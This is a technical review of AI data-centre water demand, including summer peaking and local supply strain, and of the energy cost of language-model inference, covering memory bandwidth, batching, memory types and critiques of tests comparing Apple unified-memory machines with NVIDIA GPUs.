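The high inputs are also less credible. A 2025 study took them from the Berkeley laboratory's 2016 report, and the 7.6-litre figure is based on power-station data from 1995 to 2000. The WUE and PUE values assume mostly air-cooled racks, which poorly represent the AI servers that companies will be adding in 2030. The low estimate is probably too low, because it excludes hydropower and assumes that the whole industry, including older data centres, moves rapidly to liquid cooling.

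Masanet scored each study from 1 to 3 on up to 22 criteria. The study by Xiao and colleagues was the only one to get full marks for using WUE, PUE and electricity factors that fit its place, period and technology. It got the lowest mark for explaining hydropower and for separating its results into parts. Without separate results, it is hard to compare with a study of cooling alone. The UN University report got the lowest mark on 18 of the 22 criteria. The Rystad article got full marks for stating its scope, using consistent terms and presenting separate results, but the lowest mark on the other 11 criteria that applied to it. These included the treatment of uncertainty, where the lowest mark seems harsh for a forecast with three scenarios.

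The scores measure how well each study documents and supports its choices, so a low score does not prove a total is wrong. Masanet has also published several papers with the Berkeley researchers, whose 2024 report scores well. Even so, the review gives good reason to prefer Xiao and colleagues' inputs to the UN University's for American AI servers, and to treat the Rystad totals as estimates that outsiders can't check.

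Many of the studies also have less visible problems. More than a third of those that estimate direct water use litres per kilowatt-hour of *total* electricity, but WUE is measured per kilowatt-hour of computing energy, so mixing the two causes errors. None reports how operators measured the WUE and PUE values it uses, although companies report WUE on different bases. If data centres consume three-quarters of the water they withdraw, treating withdrawal as consumption overstates consumption by a third.

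### Summer peaks and local supplies

A water utility has to build pipes, pumps and treatment plants for its busiest day, and data centres need the most cooling water in the hottest weather, when other customers' demand is also highest. Annual national totals don't show this peak. The 2030 withdrawals that Han and colleagues project for American data centres would be only 0.6% to 1.1% of all withdrawals by public water systems.

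A site's peaking factor is its water use on the highest-use day divided by its average daily use. For data centres it is often 6 and sometimes above 10. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues, 2026) gives 1.5 to 2.5 for other users. A site that used the same amount of water on each of the 61 hottest days of the year, and none on the rest, would have a peaking factor of 6. Its annual WUE could be very low, but the utility would still need to reserve enough capacity for those 61 days. If the operator raised rack temperatures so that the site evaporated water on only 30 days, annual use would halve, but peak daily use could stay the same.

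Han and colleagues estimate that American data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day (2.6 to 5.5 billion litres) of new water capacity between 2024 and 2030 if water efficiency does not improve. New York City's supply averages about 3.8 billion litres a day. Annual withdrawals of 80 to 150 billion gallons average only 220 to 410 million gallons a day. If efficiency improves by 10% a year, the new capacity needed falls to 227 to 604 million gallons a day. Without that improvement, they value the capacity at $7 billion to $58 billion, which is small beside spending on data centres but large for many local utilities.

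The study by Han and colleagues was the only one of the 31 in Masanet's review to quantify peak capacity, and it scored well for clarity and for its choice of WUE. Its weakest input is the peaking factor, because operators rarely publish their peak use. Han and colleagues therefore set conservative values from permits, utility records and planning documents. The companies in their sample run about 86% of the computing load at the largest cloud operators' sites but only 22% of the load in rented data centres, which make up the largest part of the American market.

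Data centres strain water supplies in particular places. In Newton County, Georgia, the request for one proposed data centre was 6 million gallons a day, enough to use up the county's spare supply, and a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water". Meta may have to wait until 2031 for the full 8 million gallons a day for its campus in Lebanon, Indiana, because the new supply and treatment works will take about six years, longer than it takes to build most data centres.

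Akinade and colleagues compared the cooling demand of ten American sites with what the local utility can deliver on its busiest day. The results range from 0.2% of the utility's capacity to 134%. They also cite a study that compared the same withdrawal, 14 million litres a day, with the drought flow available from different rivers. It came to 0.05% on the Missouri and 104% on the Salt River in Arizona. A figure above 100% does not mean that taps would run dry, since cities store water and can bring it from elsewhere, but it does mean that the river alone could not supply the site in a drought. (Shaolei Ren is an author of both this study and the one on peak capacity, so they are not fully independent.)

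Le and Selvaraju expect regions with high or extremely high water stress to account for 34% of data centres' direct water use worldwide in 2030. They estimate that requiring the least water-intensive cooling in those regions would cut consumption there by 45%.

Dry cooling reduces demand on the water utility but can add to the electricity grid's summer peak. At a planned campus in Louisiana, evaporative cooling would reduce electricity demand by 25% to 35% compared with dry cooling, in the season when regional demand is highest. Dry cooling is the better choice where water is short and the grid has spare capacity, but a cooling tower may do less harm where the reverse is true. Operators can reduce either peak by filling tanks with water or chilled water when demand is low and using it during the hottest hours. A tank that covers a hot afternoon is much easier to build than one that covers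 a heatwave of several weeks, so storage reduces hourly peaks more readily than seasonal ones.

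## Why memory dominates the energy of inference

New hardware can lower the forecasts above only if it does the same work with less energy. During inference, a chip can use far more energy fetching a model's weights from memory than calculating with them. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for NVIDIA's A100, an older data-centre GPU. Reading one 16-bit weight from memory takes about 210 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while the two operations that use it take 1.4. The paper takes these figures from published measurements and uses them to predict the energy of its own A100 runs, with average errors of 3% to 7%.

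Memory does not always dominate. At a November 2024 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence–Related Data Center Electricity Use and Emissions* (2025), Vivienne Sze of MIT said that moving data uses much more of AI's energy than computation does. William Dally of NVIDIA, answering a question about training, said that most of the energy goes to computation. Training uses each weight it reads for many tokens, and so does inference with large batches.

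### The bandwidth limit

During decode, a chip has to fetch the weights again for every token because its own fast memory is too small to hold them. The A100 has 40 megabytes of shared cache, while a model with 70 billion weights takes up 35 GB even at 4 bits per weight. If each pass through the model produces one token, speed has a ceiling:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

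The bytes read to generate each token include the key-value cache as well as the model's weights. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers with eight sets of keys and values each, according to Benazir and Lin, so its cache takes 328 kilobytes per token at two bytes per number, or 0.34 GB for a context of 1,024 tokens. With the weights and this cache to read for each new token, an A100 that reads 2,040 GB a second could produce at most 58 tokens a second, an M3 Ultra 23 and a DGX Spark 8.

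Storing each weight in fewer bits raises the maximum speed of inference and saves energy. *Any-Rate* (2026), which proposes a compression method, estimates energy from the bits read and the arithmetic done. Tripling the assumed energy per bit changes the estimated saving by less than 0.4 percentage points, because the saving depends almost entirely on how many bits the chip reads. But the chip must also unpack compressed weights before using them. Benazir and Lin found that at very low precision, unpacking slows Apple's chips more than memory does, and that a 2-bit model can run faster than a 1-bit one.

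Operators of large services can get past one chip's bandwidth limit by splitting a model across several chips, which adds their bandwidths together. The chips then have to wait for one another's results in every layer. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) estimates that Llama 3 70B could reach about 234 tokens a second per user on 26 H100s, and that adding more GPUs would make it slower. At that scale, Erdil considers communication delays a bigger constraint on speed than memory bandwidth. The delays also use energy, since chips still draw power while they wait.

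### Energy per token

Running time alone is a poor guide to energy. Karfakis and colleagues measured A100 runs that took almost the same time but differed in energy use by a factor of up to 6.6, because the chips did different amounts of work. Their model therefore multiplies the amount of each kind of work by the energy it uses per unit, then adds idle power multiplied by time.

Adding up these costs for one decode step and dividing by the number of requests in the batch gives:

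energy per token ≈ (weight bytes × 8 × energy per bit) ÷ batch size + cache bytes × 8 × energy per bit + arithmetic + idle power ÷ token rate

The token rate is the total for all requests in the batch. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) uses a similar breakdown but also counts cache writes, which are tiny during decode, and corrects the result with factors fitted to measurements.

The table applies the formula to the 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits on an 80 GB A100. It uses 13.1 picojoules per bit read, including the energy to move the bit through the chip, and 0.70 picojoules per arithmetic operation, both from Karfakis and colleagues. Idle power is 80 watts, a fifth of the chip's 400-watt rating, which is the share Smith and colleagues assume for AI servers. Energies in the table are in millijoules per token.

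| Batch size | Tokens of context per request | Weights | Cache | Arithmetic | Idle power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 3,668 | 35 | 98 | 1,386 | 5,187 |
| 64 | 1,024 | 57 | 35 | 98 | 48 | 238 |
| 16 | 8,192 | 229 | 281 | 98 | 191 | 799 |
| 64 (needs 207 GB) | 8,192 | 57 | 281 | 98 | 127 | 563 |

With short contexts, processing 64 requests together instead of one cuts the energy for reading weights 64-fold but the total only 22-fold, from 5.2 joules to 0.24. Arithmetic is then the largest item, at 41% of the total, slightly more than all memory reads combined.

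Batching also stops raising speed at some point. Erdil derives the critical batch size, at which the arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights:

critical batch size = bytes per weight × operations per second ÷ (2 × bandwidth)

The A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its critical batch size is about 150 for 16-bit weights and 38 for 4-bit weights. With 4-bit weights, arithmetic therefore limits the chip's speed at a batch size of 64. Running at full speed would also draw about 500 watts, so the table assumes a lower speed that keeps the chip within its 400-watt rating.

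The formula probably understates how much batching helps. GPUs do matrix arithmetic in blocks of fixed size, and when a batch is too small to fill a block, the chip pads it with zeros and processes those too. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 running Llama 3.1 8B did up to 64 times as many matrix operations as it needed. This padding accounted for up to a fifth of the energy used above idle. If the 70-billion-weight model needed as much padding at a batch size of 1, the padding would add about 3 joules per token.

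### Where batching stops helping

Each request needs its own cache, so batching helps less when contexts are long. At a batch size of 64, each token's share of the weights is 547 megabytes, which equals the cache for about 1,670 tokens of context. Beyond that length, the chip spends more energy reading caches than weights. Without batching, this happens only beyond about 107,000 tokens.

Caches also take up space. Each request with 8,192 tokens of context needs 2.7 GB, so the A100 can hold only 16 of them beside the weights. In the table, this raises energy per token to 0.80 joules, more than three times the figure for 64 short requests. Some newer models compress the keys and values they store. Erdil notes that DeepSeek-V3 does this but needs four times as much arithmetic in its attention layers, which can then make arithmetic the limit in long contexts.

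Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from moderate batches. They divide much of each layer into separate blocks of weights called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Different tokens choose different experts, so a larger batch has to read more of the model. If tokens choose independently and evenly, Oncescu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunistic Expert Activation*, give the expected number of experts read per layer as:

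experts read = N × (1 − (1 − k/N)^b)

Qwen3, a Chinese family of open models, uses 8 of 128 experts per token. A batch of 16 reads about 82 experts, and a batch of 64 reads about 126. Expert reads per token therefore fall from 8 without batching to 5.2 at a batch of 16 and 2.0 at a batch of 64, which is only a fourfold reduction. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches of 32 use 62% of all experts and batches of 64 use 95%.

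Oncescu and colleagues estimate that Qwen3 needs a batch of about 1,600 before arithmetic limits its expert layers. They also tried steering tokens towards experts that other tokens in the batch already needed. At a batch size of 16, this made the expert layers 39% faster in a 30-billion-weight model and 15% faster in a 235-billion-weight model, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy.

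A big service can gather batches of that size, but this design also suits a single-user desktop machine with plenty of memory and modest bandwidth, because each token needs only a small share of the weights. The larger Qwen3 model uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token. At 4 bits per weight, it fills 118 GB of memory, but the machine reads only about 11 GB per token. The M3 Ultra's ceiling would therefore be around 74 tokens a second, three times its ceiling for the 70-billion-weight model.

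### Energy per bit in different memories

Most published figures for the energy needed to read one bit from memory fall between 3 and 10 picojoules, but they do not all cover the same equipment. In *Understanding the Power Consumption of Modern High Bandwidth Memory*, Olgun, Galanopoulos and colleagues (2026) ran a memory-intensive test on three NVIDIA H200 GPUs. The memory drew up to 248 watts, about 35% of the GPU's 700-watt power budget, while delivering 4.52 terabytes a second. This works out at 6.9 picojoules per bit. *RPU* (2026), a proposal for an inference chip, cites a reported value of only 3.44 picojoules per bit for the same kind of memory, HBM3E.

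NVIDIA's *Grace Performance Tuning Guide* gives about 16 watts at 500 GB a second for low-power memory, or 4 picojoules per bit. Ma and Patterson's rough power figures imply 7.4 picojoules per bit for LPDDR5 and 3.1 for HBM4. GDDR, the memory on most gaming and workstation graphics cards, uses a similar amount. Jon Peddie Research's *Ray tracing loves memory Micron returns the love* gives 6.5 for GDDR6 and 4.5 for GDDR7, using figures from the memory maker Micron.

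| Memory | Low figure (pJ per bit) | Source | High figure (pJ per bit) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 3.4 | *RPU* | 6.9 | Olgun and colleagues |
| HBM4 | 3.1 | Ma and Patterson | 6.7 | Olgun and colleagues (modelled) |
| LPDDR5 and LPDDR5X | 4.0 | NVIDIA | 7.4 | Ma and Patterson |
| GDDR7 | 4.5 | Jon Peddie Research | 10.0 | Karfakis and colleagues |

Comparisons within one source are more reliable than comparisons across the table, and none shows LPDDR using less energy than HBM. In Ma and Patterson's figures, HBM4 is more than twice as efficient as LPDDR5. Karfakis and colleagues use 4.6 picojoules for the A100's HBM and 5.0 for LPDDR5X, excluding losses in the processor and links. Evans's *NVIDIA Grace*, slides about NVIDIA's server processor, gives HBM2E and LPDDR5X the same power per unit of bandwidth. *LLMET* (2026) assumes 6.6 picojoules for both LPDDR5 and HBM2E.

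LPDDR (low-power DDR) uses less power per unit of bandwidth than DDR5, the standard memory of server CPUs. Evans's slides put the difference at a factor of eight, and Ma and Patterson's figures imply a factor of four. LPDDR is also cheaper than HBM. NVIDIA says that HBM2E costs more than three times as much per gigabyte as LPDDR and offers an eighth of the maximum capacity.

Changing the memory would affect only part of the energy in the A100 example, because 8.5 of the 13.1 picojoules per bit go to moving data through the GPU itself. Based on the values in the table, replacing HBM with LPDDR at the same bandwidth, with nothing else changed, would have an effect on energy per token at a batch size of 1 ranging from a 3% decrease to a 15% increase.

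### Four effects credited to unified memory

Unified-memory machines can differ from ordinary GPU servers in four ways that affect energy use. They do not copy data between processors, they often have more memory for the GPU to use, many use low-power memory, and many run at lower clock speeds and draw less power when idle. When a model already fits in a GPU's own memory, lower clock speeds and lower idle power save energy most reliably.

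A discrete GPU has to load the model from the host computer, usually over PCIe, but avoiding this copy would save almost no energy. Evans gives 1.3 picojoules per bit for the link between NVIDIA's Grace processor and its GPU, and says it is more than five times as efficient as PCIe. Loading 35 GB over PCIe would therefore take about 2 joules in the link, less than the A100 needs for a single token without batching. The server loads the model once and then produces thousands or millions of tokens.

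Copying weights uses a lot of energy when the model does not fit in the GPU's memory. At 16 bits per weight, a 70-billion-weight model takes up 140 GB. On an H100 with 96 GB, at least 44 GB would have to stay in the host's memory and cross the link to the GPU for every decode step. That takes about 0.7 seconds over PCIe at 64 GB a second in each direction, and 0.1 seconds over NVIDIA's faster link. If the GPU draws 140 watts while it waits, it uses 96 joules over PCIe and 14 over the faster link. The PCIe transfer itself uses only about 2 joules, so nearly all the wasted energy is what the GPU draws while waiting.

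This probably explains much of the result Micron reports in *Every watt matters* (Vazhkudai, 2025), where a system with LPDDR5X used 73% less energy to run Llama 3 70B than one with DDR5, and had five times the throughput. Micron's *Low-Power (LP) Memory in the Data Center* shows that both systems had the same GPU, an H100 with 96 GB of HBM3, but different main processors and host memory. The link to the GPU was also seven times as fast in the LPDDR5X system. If the weights were at 16 bits, they did not fit in the GPU's memory, and the faster link would have mattered most. The energy and throughput figures imply that the LPDDR5X system drew about 35% more power on average, so it saved energy by finishing sooner. The result is therefore weak evidence that the memory chips themselves save energy.

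**More capacity.** Benazir and Lin say that about 75% of a Mac's memory is usable, which is 144 GB on their M2 Ultra. The 140 GB of weights in this example would just fit, and the machine could produce at most about 6 tokens a second, compared with fewer than 2 for the H100 on PCIe.

When the model does fit in memory, extra capacity saves energy only if the operator uses it for larger batches. Karfakis and colleagues modelled this with the larger Qwen3 model on up to 16 GPUs, giving each GPU 40 GB of HBM, 128 GB of GDDR7 or 640 GB of LPDDR5X, with the same bandwidth and idle power. The LPDDR5X sat behind an external link, which raised its energy use to 24.0 picojoules per bit, compared with 13.1 for HBM.

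Above 20 tokens a second per user, all three systems used the same small batches, and HBM produced 25% to 29% more tokens per joule than LPDDR5X. At lower speeds, the larger memories could hold bigger batches. GDDR7 was the most efficient from 20 down to 6 tokens a second, with up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule as HBM, and LPDDR5X was the most efficient below that. This supports using large, slow memory for work that can wait, but the HBM system's 40 GB is small by current standards. A GPU with 144 GB of HBM, as some Grace Hopper systems have, could hold much larger batches.

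Low-power memory (LPDDR) changes the energy of every read, whether or not the model fits in the GPU's own memory. The published figures suggest that replacing HBM with LPDDR for the weights saves little energy or even increases its use. Replacing DDR5 with LPDDR can save considerably more when the GPU keeps reading weights from host memory.

A chip running at a lower clock speed can usually run at a lower voltage, and the energy of each operation falls roughly with the square of the voltage. During decode with small batches, the arithmetic units spend much of their time waiting for memory, so slowing them down may barely delay the answer. If the answer does take longer, the chip draws idle power for longer. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025) therefore treats clock speed as a factor in both the energy of operations and the energy used by idle power. Operators can also slow down a discrete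 GPU. In some tests, Karfakis and colleagues fixed an A100 at 1,065 megahertz.

When a chip decodes without a break, its idle energy per token depends on its idle power per unit of bandwidth. The M3 Ultra has 40% of the A100's bandwidth, so it would have to idle below 32 watts to use less idle energy per token than the A100 when serving one user. The DGX Spark would have to idle below 11 watts.

Low idle power matters much more when requests are scarce. If the A100 in the first row of the table worked only 20% of the time, idle power would add 6.9 joules per token instead of 1.4, and the total would double to 10.7 joules. Even if it ran batches of 64 whenever it worked, idle power would make up more than half of the total. A low-power machine could save energy under these conditions even if its memory were no better, as long as handling the busiest hours didn't require so many extra units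 that their combined idle power cancelled the saving.

### Designing chips around memory

Ma and Patterson argue that new inference hardware should improve memory and the links between chips before arithmetic. The 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, but their memory bandwidth rose only 17-fold. The price of HBM per gigabyte and per unit of bandwidth also rose 35% between 2023 and 2025. Cerebras and Groq built chips that relied entirely on fast on-chip memory, but models outgrew it and both companies had to add external memory.

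They propose four directions:

- Stacks of flash memory could hold ten times as much as HBM. By their rough figures, a stack might use up to twice as much energy per bit as HBM4, so any saving would come from needing fewer chips to hold a model. Flash wears out with repeated writing, so it could store weights but not a constantly changing key-value cache.
- Processors on separate chips close to the memory could deliver two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt.
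- Stacking memory and logic vertically shortens the path that data travels. Putting the processor in the base of an HBM stack could cut power by a factor of two to three at the same bandwidth.
- Faster connections between chips would reduce waiting, especially for the small messages that decode sends.

*RPU* proposes small HBM modules of 768 megabytes instead of large memory pools. These modules would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, and the paper's figure for HBM3E is 2.4 times as high. The memory would cost 81% more per gigabyte but deliver five times as much bandwidth per dollar. An operator would need many modules to hold a large model, so the design suits services where fast answers matter.

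Karfakis and colleagues also modelled memory stacked on an A100-sized chip. A 250-watt version with no improvement in arithmetic decoded 1.85 times as fast as a 400-watt A100. If both drew their full rated power, the stacked chip would use about a third as much energy per token as the A100. Training speed improved by only 17%, because training depends much more on arithmetic.

Another of their results complicates the case for putting memory first. They modelled DeepSeek-V3 running on 144 A100s, with a minimum speed of 15 tokens a second for each user. If the operator kept the same batch size and division of work, doubling either arithmetic speed or bandwidth saved at most 6% of the energy. If the operator could change those settings, doubling arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling bandwidth 26%. Faster arithmetic allowed larger batches within the same time limit, which spread weight reads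 and idle power over more tokens. Ma and Patterson's argument is therefore strongest for services that keep batches small, either because users want fast answers or because long contexts fill the memory.

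## Laboratory tests of unified-memory machines

Since November 2025, five tests have compared how much energy unified-memory machines and GPUs use to run language models. The unified-memory machines used anywhere from about 40 times less energy than a GPU to seven times more.

*Silicon Showdown* (Javat and Kazakov, 2026) reports that an Apple M3 Ultra produced up to 23 times as many tokens per joule as an RTX 5090, NVIDIA's fastest desktop graphics card. *GreenBench* (Kannan, Firke and colleagues, 2026) claims a 30- to 40-fold advantage for an Apple laptop over data-centre GPUs. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (Fonał, 2026) calculates a much smaller advantage. *Exploring Apple Silicon's local AI performance with the Mac Studio* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) compares three unified-memory machines with one another. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon,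 Narayan and colleagues, 2025) found that a Mac used more energy than data-centre chips running identical models.

The last column gives the energy ratio, so a value below 1 is a saving for the unified-memory machine.

| Test | Unified-memory machine | Compared with | Models | Source of the power figures | Reported energy ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Javat and Kazakov | Apple M3 Ultra | RTX 5090 | 1.5 billion weights | Software readings on both | 0.04 |
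| Kannan and colleagues | Apple M4 Pro | NVIDIA H100 | 3 to 9 billion weights | Estimates on both | 0.02–0.06 |
| Fonał | Apple M2 Pro | NVIDIA A100, RTX 4090 | 11 billion weights | Rated power on both | 0.87, 0.36 |
| Tom's Hardware | Apple M4 Max | NVIDIA GB10, AMD Strix Halo | gpt-oss-120b | Energy for the whole task | Between the other two |
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Apple M4 Max | NVIDIA B200, SambaNova SN40L | 4 to 120 billion weights | Software readings | 1.6–7.4 |

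All of these figures are for a batch size of 1.

### What the power readings leave out

Testers often read power from software instead of a meter. On NVIDIA machines, the reading covers the GPU and its own memory but not the rest of the computer. On Apple machines, it comes from the powermetrics tool, which estimates the power of parts of the chip such as the CPU and GPU. Apple warns in the tool's manual, *powermetrics(1)*, that these estimates may be inaccurate and advises against using them to compare devices.

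Apple power readings usually leave out memory. This is their most serious omission, because fetching weights from memory takes most of the energy in single-user decoding. In *What is "Package Power" in Powermetrics?*, a developer on Apple's forum found that the tool's "package power" does not seem to include memory. NVIDIA readings do include the memory that holds the weights.

The tool may also miss power used inside the chip. In *Powermetrics GPU power vs system DC power discrepancy on M4 Max*, another developer ran a heavy GPU workload on a Mac Studio desktop. The GPU reading rose by 65 watts, but the whole system's input power rose by 179 watts. This is one person's measurement on one machine. The gap also changed with the amount of data the workload moved, so multiplying the published readings by a fixed factor would not correct them.

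Measurements at the wall socket provide a rough check. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists 9 watts at idle and a maximum of 270 watts for the M3 Ultra model, and 6 watts at idle and a maximum of 145 watts for a smaller M4 Max model. The developer's M4 Max drew more than 145 watts, perhaps because it had a larger GPU or a heavier workload.

### Checking the largest claims

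Javat and Kazakov used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model with 16-bit weights. They gave it prompts of about 16 to 500 tokens and had it produce 256 tokens each time. The M3 Ultra generated 155 tokens a second and the RTX 5090 generated 265. They published the 23-fold energy result without the power readings behind it, but the speeds allow a check:

Apple power ÷ GPU power = (155 ÷ 265) ÷ 23 = 2.5%

If the RTX 5090 drew its rated 575 watts, the M3 Ultra drew about 15 watts. The model's weights take up about 3 GB, so producing 155 tokens a second requires reading at least 465 GB a second. At the published 4.0 to 7.4 picojoules per bit for LPDDR5 memory, those reads alone use 15 to 28 watts, which leaves no power for the processor.

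The RTX 5090 probably drew less than 575 watts, since it was using only about 44% of its memory bandwidth, and this makes the claimed 23-fold advantage harder to believe. If the GPU drew 300 watts, the M3 Ultra would have had to draw less than 8 watts, which is below Apple's figure for an idle machine. The advantage therefore can't apply to the whole computer. The Apple reading most likely left out the memory.

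The Mac may still have used less energy. If it drew 100 watts at the wall, which is a guess, it used 0.65 joules per token. The graphics card, without the rest of its computer, would have used 1.1 joules per token at 300 watts or 2.2 at 575. On these figures, the Mac used 0.3 to 0.6 times as much energy per token as the card.

Kannan and colleagues ran five models, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip. The models answered multiple-choice questions, summarised news articles and wrote code. Apple's powermetrics tool showed at most 0.47 watts for the CPU and GPU together, compared with 0.27 watts when idle. For the 3-billion-weight model, this works out at 4.4 millijoules per token. At the A100's 0.70 picojoules per operation, the arithmetic alone would take 4.2 millijoules, leaving almost no energy for moving 2 GB of weights through the chip.

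They acknowledge that the reading excludes memory, and use 10 watts for the whole laptop when they compare it with other hardware. That figure is also an estimate, based on Apple's specifications and an earlier test of a smaller model on a smaller chip. When the 3-billion-weight model writes code at 91 tokens a second, it reads about 183 GB of weights a second, which would take 6 to 11 watts in the memory alone. In *M4 Mac mini's efficiency is incredible*, Geerling (2024) measured 42 watts for a desktop with the smaller M4 chip under full CPU load. Although that was a different kind of work, 10 watts looks low for an M4 Pro running a language model.

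Some of the speeds are impossible if the model reads all its weights for each token. On the multiple-choice questions, the smallest model, at 2.0 GB, reached 175.9 tokens a second. This would need 352 GB a second, but the laptop's memory can deliver only 273, enough for about 136 tokens. A 4.7 GB model reached 96.9 tokens a second on the same questions, which would need 455 GB a second. The very short answers may have distorted the timing. Prefill produces the first token of an answer, so if the timer starts after prefill but the software still counts that token, a two-token answer appears to take half as long per token. Kannan and colleagues calculate energy per token by dividing the assumed 10 watts by speed, so overstated speeds also make the laptop look more efficient.

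The paper's H100 figure of 4 joules per token is also an estimate, calculated by dividing 400 watts by 100 tokens a second. A Grace Hopper's GPU reads about 3,000 GB a second from memory, so in principle it could produce more than 600 tokens a second with the 4.7 GB model.

The largest advantages also come from comparing a model of 3 or 3.8 billion weights on the laptop with one of 7 billion on the H100. With 7 billion on both, the advantage falls to between 18- and 20-fold, even on their own numbers. If the laptop drew 40 watts, it would be about fivefold, and if the H100 also ran twice as fast at the same power, it would be two- to threefold. (The carbon emissions in the same study are about 100 times lower than its own formula gives.)

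### Power per unit of bandwidth

Fonał tested Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion 8-bit weights, on an M2 Pro. It produced about 15 tokens a second, or one every 67 milliseconds. Reading the 11.3 GB of weights at the chip's full 200 GB a second takes 56 milliseconds, so memory bandwidth was the main limit.

Fonał estimated energy use by dividing the M2 Pro's rated power of 30 watts by its speed in tokens per second, which gives 2.0 joules per token. The same calculation gives 2.3 joules for an A100, 3.3 for NVIDIA's L4 (a small data-centre card) and 5.6 for an RTX 4090. Only the M2 Pro's speed was measured. The other speeds are estimates from published tests, and actual power could differ from the ratings.

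At these speeds, all four chips use roughly 80% to 90% of their bandwidth. Their energy per token therefore depends almost entirely on one ratio:

energy per token ≈ bytes read × (power ÷ bandwidth used)

The table compares power and bandwidth for these and other chips. The H200 and B200 figures are from Saad-Falcon and colleagues.

| Chip | Power | Peak bandwidth (GB/s) | Watts per 100 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
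| NVIDIA B200 | 1,000 W (rated) | 8,000 | 13 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 700 W (rated) | 4,800 | 15 |
| Apple M2 Pro | 30 W (rated) | 200 | 15 |
| NVIDIA A100, PCIe version | 250 W (rated) | 1,555 | 16 |
| NVIDIA L4 | 72 W (rated) | 300 | 24 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 575 W (rated) | 1,792 | 32 |
| Apple M3 Ultra | 270 W (whole machine, maximum) | 819 | 33 |
| NVIDIA RTX 4090 | 450 W (rated) | 1,008 | 45 |

These values are rough because chips usually draw less than their maximum during single-user decoding. A B200 in the Stanford tests drew only about 255 watts. The figure for the M3 Ultra covers the whole machine, including its power supply, which makes it look worse than the others.

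The table helps explain why comparisons with desktop graphics cards favour Apple. Data-centre GPUs, which the 2030 forecasts are about, have much more bandwidth per watt than the RTX cards. In Fonał's figures, the M2 Pro saves 64% compared with an RTX 4090 but only 13% compared with an A100.

Including the rest of each computer increases the saving. Fonał puts the whole M2 Pro machine at 2.7 joules per token. Applying Epoch AI's factors for newer servers would raise the A100's figure from 2.3 joules to about 4 joules for all the computing equipment. The M2 Pro machine would then use about 0.7 times as much energy per token as the A100 system, still with one user at a time.

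### Large models and long prompts

Javat and Kazakov also tested a model too large for the GPU's memory, Llama 3.3 70B at 4 bits per weight. The RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so they had to run a quarter of the model on the CPU from the computer's main memory, and speed fell to 2.3 tokens a second. The M3 Ultra held the whole model and produced 13.1 tokens a second.

They do not give energy results for this test, but Apple's figures imply that the Mac used at most 270 watts, or 20.6 joules per token. The desktop computer would have to run on 47 watts to match that, which is hardly possible with both its GPU and CPU working. The Mac therefore almost certainly used less energy.

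The advantage may disappear if the user accepts a more heavily compressed model. At about 3 bits per weight, the same model fitted on the RTX 5090 and ran at 46.5 tokens a second. At the card's rated power, that is 12.4 joules per token, and the M3 Ultra would have to draw less than about 160 watts to beat it. However, the GPU is running a less accurate version of the model in this comparison. Data centres run into this memory limit less often, because an H200 has 141 GB of memory and operators can spread a model over several GPUs.

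Mixture-of-experts models made poor use of the M3 Ultra's memory bandwidth. Qwen3-Next-80B uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion weights per token, or 1.5 GB at 4 bits. At the measured 49.1 tokens a second, the M3 Ultra was reading only about 74 GB of weights a second, 9% of its peak. The M4 Pro, with a third of the bandwidth, was slightly faster at 52.3 tokens a second. Javat and Kazakov suggest that the M3 Ultra loses time passing data between its two joined chips. The model runs far slower on the M3 Ultra than its bandwidth would allow, and each token takes more energy as a result because the machine's power draw is constant.

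Most of these tests used short prompts, so they provide little evidence about prefill. Tom's Hardware measured the energy used for a longer task with gpt-oss-120b, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. Each machine processed a 2,048-token prompt on top of a 32,768-token context, then generated 1,024 tokens. The machine with NVIDIA's GB10 chip used the least energy, followed by the M4 Max and then Strix Halo.

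The M4 Max has twice the GB10's bandwidth and generated the answer faster, so it could have come first in a test of decode alone. But the GB10 read the prompt so much faster that it finished the whole task well ahead. This is consistent with Willison's figures, in which the GB10 performs about four times as many operations a second as the M3 Ultra, a larger chip than the M4 Max.

All three machines had 128 GB of unified LPDDR5X memory. Tom's Hardware gives nearly the same bandwidth for Strix Halo and the GB10, at 256 and 273 GB a second, but Strix Halo used the most energy of the three and the GB10 the least. Unified memory can't explain that difference, so it must come from the processors, the software or other parts of the machines.

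Newer chips may change this order. Apple's current *Mac Studio* specifications include M5 Max and M5 Ultra models. Tom's Hardware expects the M5 Max to compete with the GB10 if Apple's claims about faster prefill are true.

### The same models on a Mac and in the cloud

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, from Stanford University and the company Together AI, assembled about a million questions from real chats and reasoning tests. They compared machines by accuracy per watt, which is the share of correct answers divided by power, and accuracy per joule, which is that share divided by the energy used per question.

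When two machines run the same model with equal accuracy, the ratio of their accuracy per watt is just the ratio of their power, which ignores how long each machine takes. The paper's summary that cloud chips are 1.4 to 7.4 times as efficient mixes this measure with energy per question. The 1.4 is a power ratio between the M4 Max and the B200. In energy per question, the M4 Max used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much as the B200 and 6.5 to 7.4 times as much as the SN40L, a data-centre AI chip from SambaNova.

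In the same study, an iPhone 16 Pro running a 4-billion-weight model drew 9.5 watts, about 4% of the 240 watts reported for the M4 Max. But it took 36.8 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 for the M4 Max, so it used 350 joules per question, or 42% of the M4 Max's 840.

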